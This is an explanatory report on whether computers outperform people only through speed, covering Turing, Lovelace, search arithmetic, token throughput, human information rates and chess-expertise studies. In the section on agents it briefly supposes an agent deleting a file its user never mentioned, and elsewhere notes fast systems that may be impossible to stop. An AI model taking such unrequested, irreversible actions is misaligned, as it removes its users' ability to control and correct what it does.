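# Do computers beat humans only because they are faster? Mechanical computation, human intuition and understanding

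## What does it mean to say that computers win only by being fast?

Computers beat the best human players at chess, do calculations in seconds that would take a person years, and now write essays and programs. People often attribute these successes to speed alone, not understanding. On this view, which this report calls the speed claim, a computer works through a long list of simple steps far faster than anyone could, and understands none of them.

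Time magazine quotes a short version of the claim from Shlomo Maital, a senior research fellow at the Technion in Israel. He considers whether Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, was intelligent. He answers no, because it simply calculated an enormous number of possible moves in a fraction of a second, and "Speed is not intelligence." But he also answers yes, because it analysed those moves and picked among them well enough to beat Kasparov. The second answer is hard to reconcile with the first, since picking well takes more than calculating quickly.

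The claim relies on two ideas from computer science, algorithms and search. An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that someone can carry out without judgement, such as the long division most people learn at school. Search means examining possibilities one after another before choosing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A search can test 51, then 52, and so on until it reaches the thirty-first candidate, 81, which works because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81. A chess program also searches through moves, replies to those moves, and replies to the replies.

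### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the reasoning behind the speed claim runs like this:

1. A computer carries out an algorithm, one mechanical step after another.
2. A person with enough time and paper could carry out the same steps and would arrive at the same output.
3. Carrying out the steps takes no understanding of what they are for.
4. So the machine adds nothing but speed.

Mark Halpern, a programmer who joined IBM in 1957, defends this view in *No Ghost in the Machine*. He holds that people could in principle execute every algorithm, but that many valuable ones take millions or billions of steps. He therefore calls the computer's role "purely economic", because it makes long algorithms cheap enough to run that they are worth devising.

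Premises 2 and 3 are nearly true by definition. Logicians call a mechanical procedure an "effective method", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives four conditions for one. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions; it produces the result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error; a human being could carry it out, in practice or in principle, with only paper and pencil; and it requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person. The entry's example is the truth table, which tests whether a formula of elementary logic is true no matter which of its parts are true or false. A table for three parts has eight rows, but a table for thirty has over a billion, and a clerk who filled in one row a second without sleeping would need about 34 years to finish it.

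The "could" in premise 2 assumes that the person doing the computing never runs out of time or paper, an idealisation that *Means-fit effectivity* (2020) makes explicit. In *Not All Computational Methods Are Effective Methods*, Sprevak (2022) denies that the premise holds for every computer. His main case is the quantum computer, which has some basic operations that nobody can perform with a pencil. A clerk could simulate the machine on paper, but the work would grow with the size of the problem at a different rate, and Sprevak takes that difference to make it a different method. His objection seems right if one accepts this way of counting methods. But Deep Blue ran on ordinary digital chips, as do today's chatbots, so the objection doesn't apply to the usual examples.

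Premise 4 has a bigger problem, because it does not follow from the first three. Those compare the machine with a clerk who runs the machine's own program and differs from it mainly in speed. Kasparov played by his own methods, and that difference may have mattered as much as the difference in speed. *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast* gives a simple example. It appeared on Mind Matters, a site that argues against the idea of thinking machines. Two computers look for the x that solves x + 2 = 5. One is the fastest supercomputer in the world, but its program tries only negative numbers, so it never finds the answer. The other is a pocket calculator that counts up from 0 and finds the answer on the fourth try. With the calculator's program, the supercomputer would win easily. Speed helps only when the program suits the problem, and whether it does is independent of how fast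 the computer runs.

### Explaining, deflating, reassuring

People draw three different conclusions from the claim that computers win only by being fast. The first is that speed is enough to explain the wins. The second is that the wins are no sign of understanding. The third, which is reassuring, is that humans will stay in control of a system that is merely fast.

Halpern accepts every part of this view. He writes that Deep Blue analysed every position from scratch and relied on speed to make up for its weakness at recognising patterns. He compares the impression of thought to the impression of motion in a film, where still pictures follow one another too quickly for the eye to separate them. He also warns against mistaking a "perfectly obedient servant", however capable, for a peer.

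It is possible to accept either the explanatory or the deflationary reading without the other. The Mind Matters article rejects the explanatory reading and keeps the deflationary one, arguing that a computer succeeds because its program matches the problem, and that the programmer deserves the credit for that match. The opposite combination is also coherent. Suppose engineers could copy every step of a chess master's thinking into a machine and run it a thousand times faster. The copy would beat the master through speed alone. Anyone who thought that copying the steps also copied the understanding would then accept the explanatory reading and reject the deflationary one.

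Critics of language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, mostly rely on the deflationary reading, and their objections would hardly change if the models were slow. Diehl's *Word Calculators are Useful, but they're not Smart* likens such a model to a pocket calculator, which excels at arithmetic without understanding number theory. *Intelligence Demands More than Pressing a Lever to Obtain Water* (Mind Matters, 2025) expresses astonishment that people take "glib, confident answers" for intelligence.

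One of Halpern's own examples makes it harder to argue that a machine that is merely fast stays under human control. He says an antiballistic missile defence is so complex that no user can be expected to correct a designer's oversight in the heat of battle. Such a system might understand nothing and owe all its success to speed, yet still be impossible to stop when someone wanted to. The mathematician Norbert Wiener attacked the reassuring reading largely on these grounds. Nor would understanding by itself end human control, since many human experts understand their work and still submit every decision to a superior. Halpern's final assurance, that robots will do exactly what people have told them to do, "not necessarily what we want them to do", promises a good deal less than the service Jeeves provides.

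### The clerk as the model for the machine

The argument is older than the electronic computer. In *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage* (1842), the military engineer Luigi Menabrea divided mathematical work into a "mechanical" part, which obeys fixed laws, and a part that needs reasoning and belongs to "the understanding". He proposed giving the mechanical part to machinery. People had already divided calculation in the same way. When the French government ordered enormous tables of logarithms and trigonometric values, the director, Gaspard de Prony, split the staff into three sections. The first prepared the formulas, and the second calculated values at selected intervals. The third, about eighty people who mostly knew only addition and subtraction, filled in the values between them.

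Menabrea's account of how such people could produce correct tables illustrates premise 3. The gaps between the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each gap is 2 larger than the one before. Someone who starts with the numbers 2, 5 and 9 can add 2 to 5 to get 7, then add 7 to 9 to get 16, the next square. Repeating the two additions gives 9 and then 25. The worker never multiplies and need not know what a square is. Charles Babbage, the English inventor, designed his Difference Engine to do the third section's job, then planned a far more general machine, the Analytical Engine, which he never completed.

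In 1843 Ada Lovelace published her translation of Menabrea's memoir with her own notes, which the archive Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces in part. In the last note, she wrote that the Engine could not originate anything or anticipate mathematical truths. Critics of machine intelligence have repeated one sentence from that note ever since: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

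Lovelace is more expansive in an earlier note. She pointed out that the Engine could solve a formula people had not worked out, as long as they knew the series of operations. Some results that science wanted took so much time, labour and money that they were "practically almost unattainable" by hand. She was also concerned with accuracy. Of about 295 coefficients calculated for the motion of the moon, astronomers disagreed on the sign of fourteen and agreed exactly on only 101. The differences usually came from errors in calculation, which the Engine would remove. Premise 4 also leaves out accuracy, even in the comparison with a clerk.

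A century later "computer" was still a job title. Many thousands of people held it in commerce, government and research, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, and a "computing machine" was any machine that did their work. Turing based his mathematical definition of computation on how these people worked. In 1936 he assumed that a human computer can distinguish only a finite number of symbols, sees only a limited stretch of paper at once, changes one square of it at a time, and passes through a finite number of states of mind. He argued that a simple abstract machine could therefore do the same work.

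Turing then removed the worker's state of mind from his account of computation as well. In a passage that *Hypercomputation* (2012) quotes, he imagines a human computer who stops work, goes away and forgets the job. To resume, this person needs only a note that explains how to carry out one step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the paper determine the state of the computation, so it doesn't depend on what the worker remembers or understands.

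Both parts of the speed claim appear in *Programmers' Handbook (1st Edition) for the Manchester Electronic Computer Mark II*, which Turing (1951) wrote for users of an early machine. In the section *General Remarks on Electronic Computers*, he explains that electronic computers are meant to carry out any rule-of-thumb process that a human operator could have done "in a disciplined but unintelligent manner", and that they should get their results "very much more quickly".

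### Turing's reply to Lovelace

Turing's 1950 paper suggests that he did not believe the speed claim, although that handbook could give the impression that he did. The paper proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. Turing thought machines probably did not need to become any faster to play it well, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. They still needed the right program, which he estimated might take sixty people fifty years to write by hand.

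Turing's first reply to Lovelace, which he took from the physicist Douglas Hartree, was that she had seen nothing to suggest a machine could learn, but this did not show that no machine could. He added that the Analytical Engine, given enough storage and speed, could in principle have mimicked any other digital machine. So if any such machine can originate something, the Engine could too, but this argument does not show that any of them can.

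Turing then took up a variant of the objection, that machines never surprise anyone. He replied that they often surprised him, because he rarely worked out in full what followed from his own instructions. He thought people who deny this assume that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict new answers from the old ones. Halpern thinks surprise is a poor test of anything, and he is probably right. Surprise depends on how much the observer has worked out, and a program can be unpredictable without being any good.

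Turing's learning machine is a stronger reply. He suggested writing a simple program for a child's mind and then teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind. A punishment signal would make whatever had just happened less likely to recur, and a reward signal would make it more likely. The machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. Turing wrote that this made it seem strange to say a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

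Halpern calls Turing's reading of Lovelace "shabby", arguing that she plainly meant the Engine could do *only* what people order. That may well be what she meant, but the argument from learning still holds, because one can accept the "only" and still ask what counts as knowing how to order something.

### Machines that learn their skills

A neural network, the kind of program behind most recent advances, is a very long formula made up of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on the result. Training sets the weights. A training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for an enormous number of examples.

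Halpern discusses a network that learns to pick out pictures of cats. He grants that nobody tells it how, and that nobody yet knows which features of a picture its answer depends on. He expects the network to look like ordinary software once investigators identify them.

One run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, consists of arithmetic, so premises 1 and 2 still apply. A clerk with the list of weights and a vast supply of paper could reproduce it, but the clerk's instructions would cover only multiplying and adding, and none would mention cats. Engineers resort to training because they know how to order a machine to do the arithmetic but not how to order it to recognize a cat. In *Are people smarter than machines?*, Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020) discuss Lovelace's sentence alongside AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go and defeated a master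 whom none of its programmers could have hoped to beat, though they doubt that it makes sense to talk of machines surpassing human intelligence.

A language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text, usually to predict the next fragment. *Jagged Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review, describes such models as networks trained to mimic human language. The model produces one fragment per forward pass, and each fragment is added to the input for the next pass. The Amazon scientist Stefano Soatto observes in *Intelligence isn't about parameter count. It's about time* that a model given a hard polynomial equation works through a solution before returning an answer. The intermediate text works rather like the note that Turing's forgetful clerk leaves on the desk.

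An agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps towards a goal. Ordinary software carries out the model's output as a command, such as running a program or opening a web page, then feeds the result back to the model and repeats. A person sets the goal, but the model chooses the steps, often without anyone approving them. Halpern wrote that the computer "never initiates any new action". That is true of an agent's arithmetic, all of which somebody ordered, but it is much harder to maintain when the agent, on step forty, deletes a file that the person who set the goal never mentioned and may not have known existed.

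## How much faster are computers, and how far can speed alone carry them?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that processors are about ten million times faster than nerve cells. A nerve cell fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor's clock, the regular signal that paces its operations, ticks about 2 billion times. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage.

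Bostrom was mainly interested in serial speed, the number of steps a system completes per second when each step depends on the one before. Anything a brain does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred such steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. Brains compensate by doing an enormous amount of work in parallel, which gives them high throughput, or total work per second. Bostrom added that nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres per second, while light in an optical link travels at 300 million metres per second.

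*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still uses the comparison. It allows a thousand transistor operations for the work of one neural firing. Since a transistor can perform a billion operations a second and a neuron fires about a hundred times a second, the transistor would still be ten thousand times faster.

### Clock speed and thinking speed

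In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil (2024) argues that we can learn little about thought from these ratios. His example is the A100, an Nvidia chip that runs neural networks. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, but the chip gets very little done in one tick. Accessing its nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and accessing the next nearest takes 200 to 350. To run a neural network, the chip must multiply large grids of numbers, and because of these delays even the smallest multiplication takes at least 4.5 millionths of a second. One big enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 millionths.

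A typical language model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen in order. Two hundred multiplications at 100 millionths of a second each take a fiftieth of a second. Each forward pass produces one token, or fragment of text, so the model can write about 50 tokens a second in sequence. The chip's clock ticks about 28 million times per token. The chip can handle many requests at once during that time, but this doesn't bring any single answer sooner.

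Erdil prefers to compare throughput. He uses an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, about as many as the H100, Nvidia's latest AI chip when he wrote. The brain uses 20 watts, compared with the chip's 700. A forward pass of a leading model needed between 10^11 and 10^12 operations, so hardware with the brain's capacity could run the model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concludes that models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, although they could do far more in parallel.

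Several readers disagreed in the discussion below the post. One pointed out that the firing of a nerve cell isn't a thought either, so any correction has to apply to both brains and computers. The same reader objected that the estimate for the brain describes what a computer might need to simulate one, and that much less computation might produce the same behaviour. Both objections seem right, and the second is more damaging because Erdil's conclusion depends heavily on that estimate.

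Another reader, an AI chip engineer, argued that 50 tokens a second reflects cost, not physics. A manufacturer could build a separate multiplying circuit for every weight in a network, much as every connection in the brain has its own hardware. For a model with 175 billion weights, this would take about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100, and the engineer expected the result to run about a million times faster than a brain. Erdil replied that a chip with 10^15 such circuits would cover about two square kilometres, and light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer answered that the circuits could be spread over thousands of chips, but conceded that slower systems earn more from the same silicon because many users can share it.

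Specialised hardware has since passed Erdil's figure, though by far less than a factor of a million. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, describes a test in which Cerebras chips ran a language model at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a program in about a second and a half. It suggests that smaller models, hardwired chips and other measures could together cut this to a hundredth of a second, but that is a guess, and nobody has shown that all those savings would combine.

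### Words per minute

Comparing how fast people and models produce or take in words is more useful. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) compiles speeds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured. On 7 June 2026, the fastest model on the list, Inception's Mercury 2, produced 1,075 tokens a second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b produced 358, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash produced 222.

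Volunteers in a Finnish study of 168,000 people typed 51 words a minute on average, according to The New York Times (2024). *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives 120 words a minute for an advanced typist and 160 for a narrator whom listeners can follow comfortably. Its estimate for reading works out at roughly 340 to 540 words a minute. The table converts tokens to words at Erdil's rate of 20 words for 50 tokens. A more common rule of thumb, three quarters of a word per token, would nearly double the figures for the models.

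| Activity | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Typing, average volunteer | 51 |
| Typing, advanced | 120 |
| Narration | 160 |
| Reading | about 340 to 540 |
| Language model at Erdil's 50 tokens a second | 1,200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, June 2026 | about 5,300 |
| Mercury 2, June 2026 | about 26,000 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash therefore writes about a hundred times as fast as the average volunteer types, and Mercury 2 about five hundred times as fast. These leads are large but far short of ten million times. The lead also depends on the task. Erdil estimates that computers multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do. For finished work, the lead could be larger than the table suggests, because people compose more slowly than they copy, or smaller, because many models write a lot of intermediate text before they answer.

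None of the four fastest models on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* is among the leaders for intelligence. Celeris-1 and K2 Horizon are the fastest, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 lead on intelligence. Erdil had noticed the same trade-off between speed and intelligence earlier. GPT-4 took longer to generate each token than its predecessor GPT-3.5, but he thought it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any task that required real thought.

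### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister try to measure the pace of human thought, including thought that involves no finger movement. They measure it in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. An advanced typist hits 10 keys a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit to what a reader could guess from the preceding characters, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Meister explained the figure to The Transmitter as a choice among about 1,000 strings of letters each second, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

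The human rate is low even when finger speed isn't the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A record holder memorised a cube in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Memory champions reach about 18 bits per second with a shuffled deck of cards and 5 with strings of binary digits, and a professional player of the video game StarCraft reaches about 10.

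One human eye, by contrast, can take in over a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister attribute much of the difference to the brain handling sensation in parallel but making decisions one at a time. They note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

"About 10" describes their own data loosely, since the rates range from roughly 5 bits per second for binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects. The rate for speech in 17 languages is 39. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimated only 3 to 4 for the mental control that selects what to process. The rate may also vary within one person. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) found that it rose with the difficulty of the task.

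Another critic, the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, told The New York Times that the rate would be vastly higher if the estimate included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. For conscious tasks, though, he called the argument "pretty airtight". Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, went further in Scientific American, describing the rate as a speed limit on conscious thought that engineering may never get around.

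Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in the answer, calculates that describing posture alone takes about 465 bits per second. It counts 14 groups of joints, gives each ten possible positions and samples them ten times a second. But this treats every posture as equally likely each time, when an arm actually moves smoothly from one position to the next. Counting the keys on a keyboard exaggerates the information in typed English for the same reason. The true figure for posture must be far lower, though it may well exceed 10 bits per second.

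*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains more clearly what the number measures. A skilled cube solver makes only a few decisions a second, such as which face to turn next. The fingers, the spinal cord, the sense of touch and the cube's mechanism do the rest, and the number doesn't include their work. Jiang also notes that nobody knows whether a faster stream of plans or meanings runs inside the head without reaching behaviour.

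The measure ignores how good the choices are, which is a bigger limitation for testing the speed claim. Picking one of 35 legal chess moves counts as about five bits, whether the player is a beginner, Kasparov or Deep Blue. By the same count, Gemini 3.5 Flash writes at about 440 bits per second and Mercury 2 at over 2,000, even if the text is wrong. Zheng and Meister nevertheless predict that machines will excel at every human task "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". This is the explanatory form of the speed claim, and their measurements of people don't support it.

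### What a speed-up buys

Speed alone decides some contests. The essay on Branwen's site describes a robot hand that plays rock-paper-scissors using a high-speed camera. The robot detects the shape that the human hand is starting to form and makes the one that beats it, so it can win every round without any insight into its opponent. In automated trading, a lead of a nanosecond may win most of the trades. AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, could control its units so quickly that researchers tried to slow it down to make the contest more interesting.

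Speed helps far less when the possibilities multiply at every step. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and this average number of options is the branching factor, b. Counting each player's turn as one move, a program that examines everything faces b positions after one move, b × b after two, and b^d after d moves. If it has time for N positions, it can look ahead to the depth d at which b^d = N, which means

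d = log(N) / log(b).

A machine that is s times as fast gets through s × N positions in the same time. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the new depth is

log(s × N) / log(b) = d + log(s) / log(b).

If each position offers b legal moves, a machine s times as fast can search log(s)/log(b) moves further in the same time, however deep the search already went. For a machine a billion times as fast, log(s) is 9. In chess, b is about 35 and log(b) is about 1.54, so the machine searches 5.8 moves further. In Go, where b is about 250, it searches 3.8 moves further, in a game that often lasts more than 200 moves. Bostrom's factor of ten million would add 4.5 moves in chess, and a factor of a hundred would add 1.3.

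Looking nearly six moves further ahead can still win a chess game if it reveals a trap that the opponent has missed, but each further move multiplies the work by 35. The clerk's truth table grows in a similar way. A machine a billion times as fast as the clerk would finish his 34 years of work on thirty parts in about a second, but it would need more than 36 years for sixty parts.

A better algorithm can save much more. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard method in chess programs, skips lines that cannot affect the final choice. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level. It then tries another move and finds that the opponent can reply by winning the queen. It doesn't need to examine the opponent's other replies, because this move is already worse than the first.

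The saving is greatest if the program always happens to try the best move first. One strong reply is then enough to rule out a bad move, so on roughly every other level of the search the program needs to check only one move instead of 35. The total falls from b^d to about 2 × b^(d/2) positions. Any speed-up then lets the program look about twice as many extra moves ahead, so a factor of a billion adds 11.7 moves in chess and 7.5 in Go.

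A full chess search 12 moves deep examines about 3.4 billion billion positions, while ideal pruning reduces this to about 3.7 billion. At a billion positions a second, the full search takes 107 years and the pruned search takes less than four seconds. Pruning therefore gives the same speedup as a machine 900 million times as fast, and at 14 moves the speedup is 35 times larger. Real programs fall short of this ideal because it requires trying the best move first, and they can only guess which move that is. Better guesses let them search deeper on the same hardware.

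### Hardware and software in computer chess

Researchers have tried to measure how much of the progress in computer chess came from faster machines and how much from better programs. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which covers chess and Go among other fields, found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke estimated that the modern program Stockfish could have played at Kasparov's level on a desktop computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer. Hippke estimated that newer algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of about a hundred.

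On either estimate, hardware deserves much of the credit but not all of it. The exact shares mean less than they seem to, because faster hardware and better algorithms each make the other more valuable. Alpha-beta pruning, for example, saves more the deeper a program searches, and faster hardware lets it search deeper.

People also disagree about what speed could have achieved with the programs of the 1990s. According to Erdil, chess programs on home computers in 1997 were rated 2,400 to 2,500, below the best humans, but would have surpassed even Deep Blue given enough time per move. Another participant in the discussion objected that extra time had historically helped people more than machines. In correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move, human experts ignored most lines and followed the important ones much deeper than the programs could. These claims are compatible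 because Erdil gives more time only to the machine, while the objection gives it to both sides, which makes the quality of the search matter more.

### If a person could run every program by hand

The strongest form of the speed claim is that every advantage a computer has over a person is an advantage in speed. The argument is that if a person could in principle carry out any ordinary program by hand, the person and the machine differ only in how long they take. This argument does not depend on evidence from chess.

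By Erdil's figures, someone who did one arithmetic operation a second without sleeping would need between 3,000 and 32,000 years to produce a single token. An answer of 500 tokens would take at least 1.6 million years, about five times as long as our species has existed.

Bostrom's classification of possible superintelligences helps show what the argument leaves out. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, explains that a speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together and does best on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, and it need not be faster at what humans can do. The guide compares the three types to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones.

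The fact that a person could execute a computer's program by hand does not show that the computer's only advantage is speed. A clerk who had the program of a quality superintelligence could reproduce its best ideas, very slowly, but would only be following instructions. If a computer could in principle simulate a brain, the same reasoning would apply to people. A beginner with a complete description of Kasparov's brain could work out his moves on paper. It would then follow that Kasparov is better than the beginner only because he is faster, which hardly anyone would accept.

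Someone who thinks a brain does more than compute can reject that example, but the same problem arises when comparing two programs. The clerk could run either the full chess search or the pruned one. On a machine that examines the same number of positions per second for both, the full search takes 107 years and the pruned one takes seconds, so the speed of the steps cannot explain the difference.

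An astronomically large gap in speed is also a difference in what can be done at all. One reader of Erdil's post remarked that programmers in 1950 already knew how to write a superhuman Go program. It would search every line of play, but it would take about a googol (10^100) years per move and need a galaxy-sized memory. With 250 options at each turn, a game of only 150 moves has about 10^360 possible lines, and a billionfold speed-up would reduce the work only to the equivalent of 10^351. No physical machine could run fast enough to search them all, so a program that beats Go masters must skip nearly all of them.

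People who ask why computers win want to know what a machine can do before the game ends. Defenders of the argument can reply that "in principle" sets no time limit, which is correct for the mathematical question of which problems have a mechanical solution at all. By that standard, a table listing the best move for every Go position would also be a perfect player.

Greater numbers do not reliably make up for lower quality either. The reading-group guide supposes that someone running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one. In the discussion that follows the guide, a contributor called PhilGoetz claims that the number of scientists grew by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, while the number of significant advances stayed about the same. Others replied that earlier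 scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The figures could be the same whether the extra scientists added little or the remaining discoveries were harder, so we cannot tell from them whether greater numbers can make up for lower quality.

Bostrom thinks speed could eventually produce quality, because any of the three kinds of superintelligence could in time create the others. A fast mind might, for instance, use its extra time to design a better one. Something similar already happens when engineers train a neural network, because they use an enormous amount of computation to get a program nobody knew how to write. A chess program that learns from millions of practice games which moves deserve attention has that judgement partly because of fast chips, even if it later examines only a handful of positions before it moves.

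## What is human intuition, and is it a kind of computation?

A chess master who looks at a board for a few seconds often sees a good move without being able to explain how. This is intuition, a judgement that someone reaches quickly and without conscious steps. Scholars disagree about whether it is a computation. The psychologist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon thought that intuition is the recognition of familiar patterns, which a machine could do too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that skilled people don't follow rules at all, and that digital computers can only follow rules. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematical insight goes beyond any algorithm.

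### What chess masters remember

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot looked for differences in how chess masters and weaker players think. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports that he found no large difference in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. Masters may even have considered fewer moves, but they examined good ones, while weaker players spent a lot of time on the consequences of bad ones.

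De Groot did find a large difference in memory. He showed players an unfamiliar position from a grandmaster game for five seconds or less, then asked them to reconstruct it. Grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares, while players below master level scored much lower.

Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur (rated Class A) and a beginner. They took middle-game and end-game positions from published games, and made random boards by scattering the pieces from such positions over the squares. Each player saw a board for five seconds, then rebuilt it from memory. The master complained that some positions looked "unreasonable" or came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, so Chase and Simon added nine calmer positions from a book of chess puzzles.

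| Pieces placed correctly after one look | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle game (24 to 26 pieces) | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| End game (12 to 15 pieces) | about 8 | about 7 | about 4 |
| Puzzle positions | 81% | 49% | 33% |

The master's advantage disappeared on the random boards, where all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master did not simply have a better memory.

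Chase and Simon proposed that masters see groups of pieces, which they called chunks. Short-term memory holds only about five items, so someone who remembers 20 or more pieces must be storing them four or five at a time, much as a reader remembers words instead of letters. The master had not just memorised famous games. He recognised four of the nine puzzle positions, but recalled them hardly any better than the other five (83 percent against 79).

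On this account, a familiar pattern also brings a suitable move to mind, and the master looks ahead only to check a few such moves. Years of practice have turned slow, deliberate reasoning into fast perception. Simon later said that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition."

The experiment supports the claim about memory better than the claim about choosing moves, because its subjects didn't have to find a good move. It also had only three subjects. Most other experiments have found that stronger players remember somewhat more even from random boards, so the contrast is less sharp than Chase and Simon's results suggest. Chunks could explain this advantage, because a random board sometimes contains a familiar group by accident.

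If Simon is right, intuition could well be a computation, because a program can compare a board with stored patterns. But the experiment doesn't show how the brain finds the matching pattern. *Expertise and Intuition*, which compares Simon's theory with Dreyfus's and offers a third, identifies further gaps, including the role of emotion and the way experts grasp a whole situation, which takes more than recognizing a few chunks.

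### When to trust an expert's intuition

Recognition works only if there is something reliable to recognise. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to establish when that is so in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied experts whose intuitions were good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

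Klein's experts included commanders of firefighting crews. Most commanders thought of only one plan, although Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare two. The commanders imagined carrying out the plan, adjusted it if they saw a problem, and turned to another only if they couldn't fix the first. Other researchers studied nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Detailed interviews about particular cases revealed the signs they were using, some of which were missing from the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

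Kahneman and Klein conclude that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fires and sick babies offer such cues, but the stock market doesn't offer reliable cues to a share's future price, because the current price already reflects any public information that would predict it. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. His hunches kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself.

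People also can't tell good intuitions from bad ones by how confident they feel. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. About half the students at top American universities got it wrong, as did about 90 percent at some less selective ones.

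In fields with weak cues, simple formulas often do better than experts. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. The formula was more accurate in 63, the expert in 8, and there was no difference in 65. In one experiment, 29 clinicians judged from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's eleven scales, then used those weights to build a formula for that clinician. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

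A formula like that takes eleven multiplications and a sum, which anyone could do by hand, so speed does not explain its success. It does better because it is consistent, while clinicians often judge the same case differently on different days. Nobody would say the formula understands the cases either. People who argue that computers win only because they are faster leave out consistency when they consider only speed and understanding as explanations.

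### Zeroing in and counting out

Dreyfus argued that the most important part of expert thought is nothing like a program. His RAND Corporation paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) discusses a chess player who was asked to think aloud. The player notices that his opponent's rook is undefended, then works out what would happen if he advanced a pawn. Dreyfus called working out the consequences, which is a kind of search, "counting out". He called noticing the rook "zeroing in", and thought that AI researchers had no account of it.

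They could reply that the player had counted out the earlier possibilities too, but unconsciously. Dreyfus thought this made little sense. If unconscious counting is fast and accurate, it should continue until the best move occurs to the player. If it isn't, it is hard to see what the player gains by switching to a slow, conscious version of the same process. A defender could answer that a quick, rough process might pick out candidate moves for a slower, more careful one to check. That is roughly how Simon's recognition and search fit together, so the dilemma is weaker than Dreyfus thought.

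His own explanation was that people take in much more than they attend to. The front of a familiar house looks thicker than a facade because the viewer is dimly aware of the rest of it. In the same way, he thought, cues from all over the board make one area look promising or dangerous, though the player never considers them one by one.

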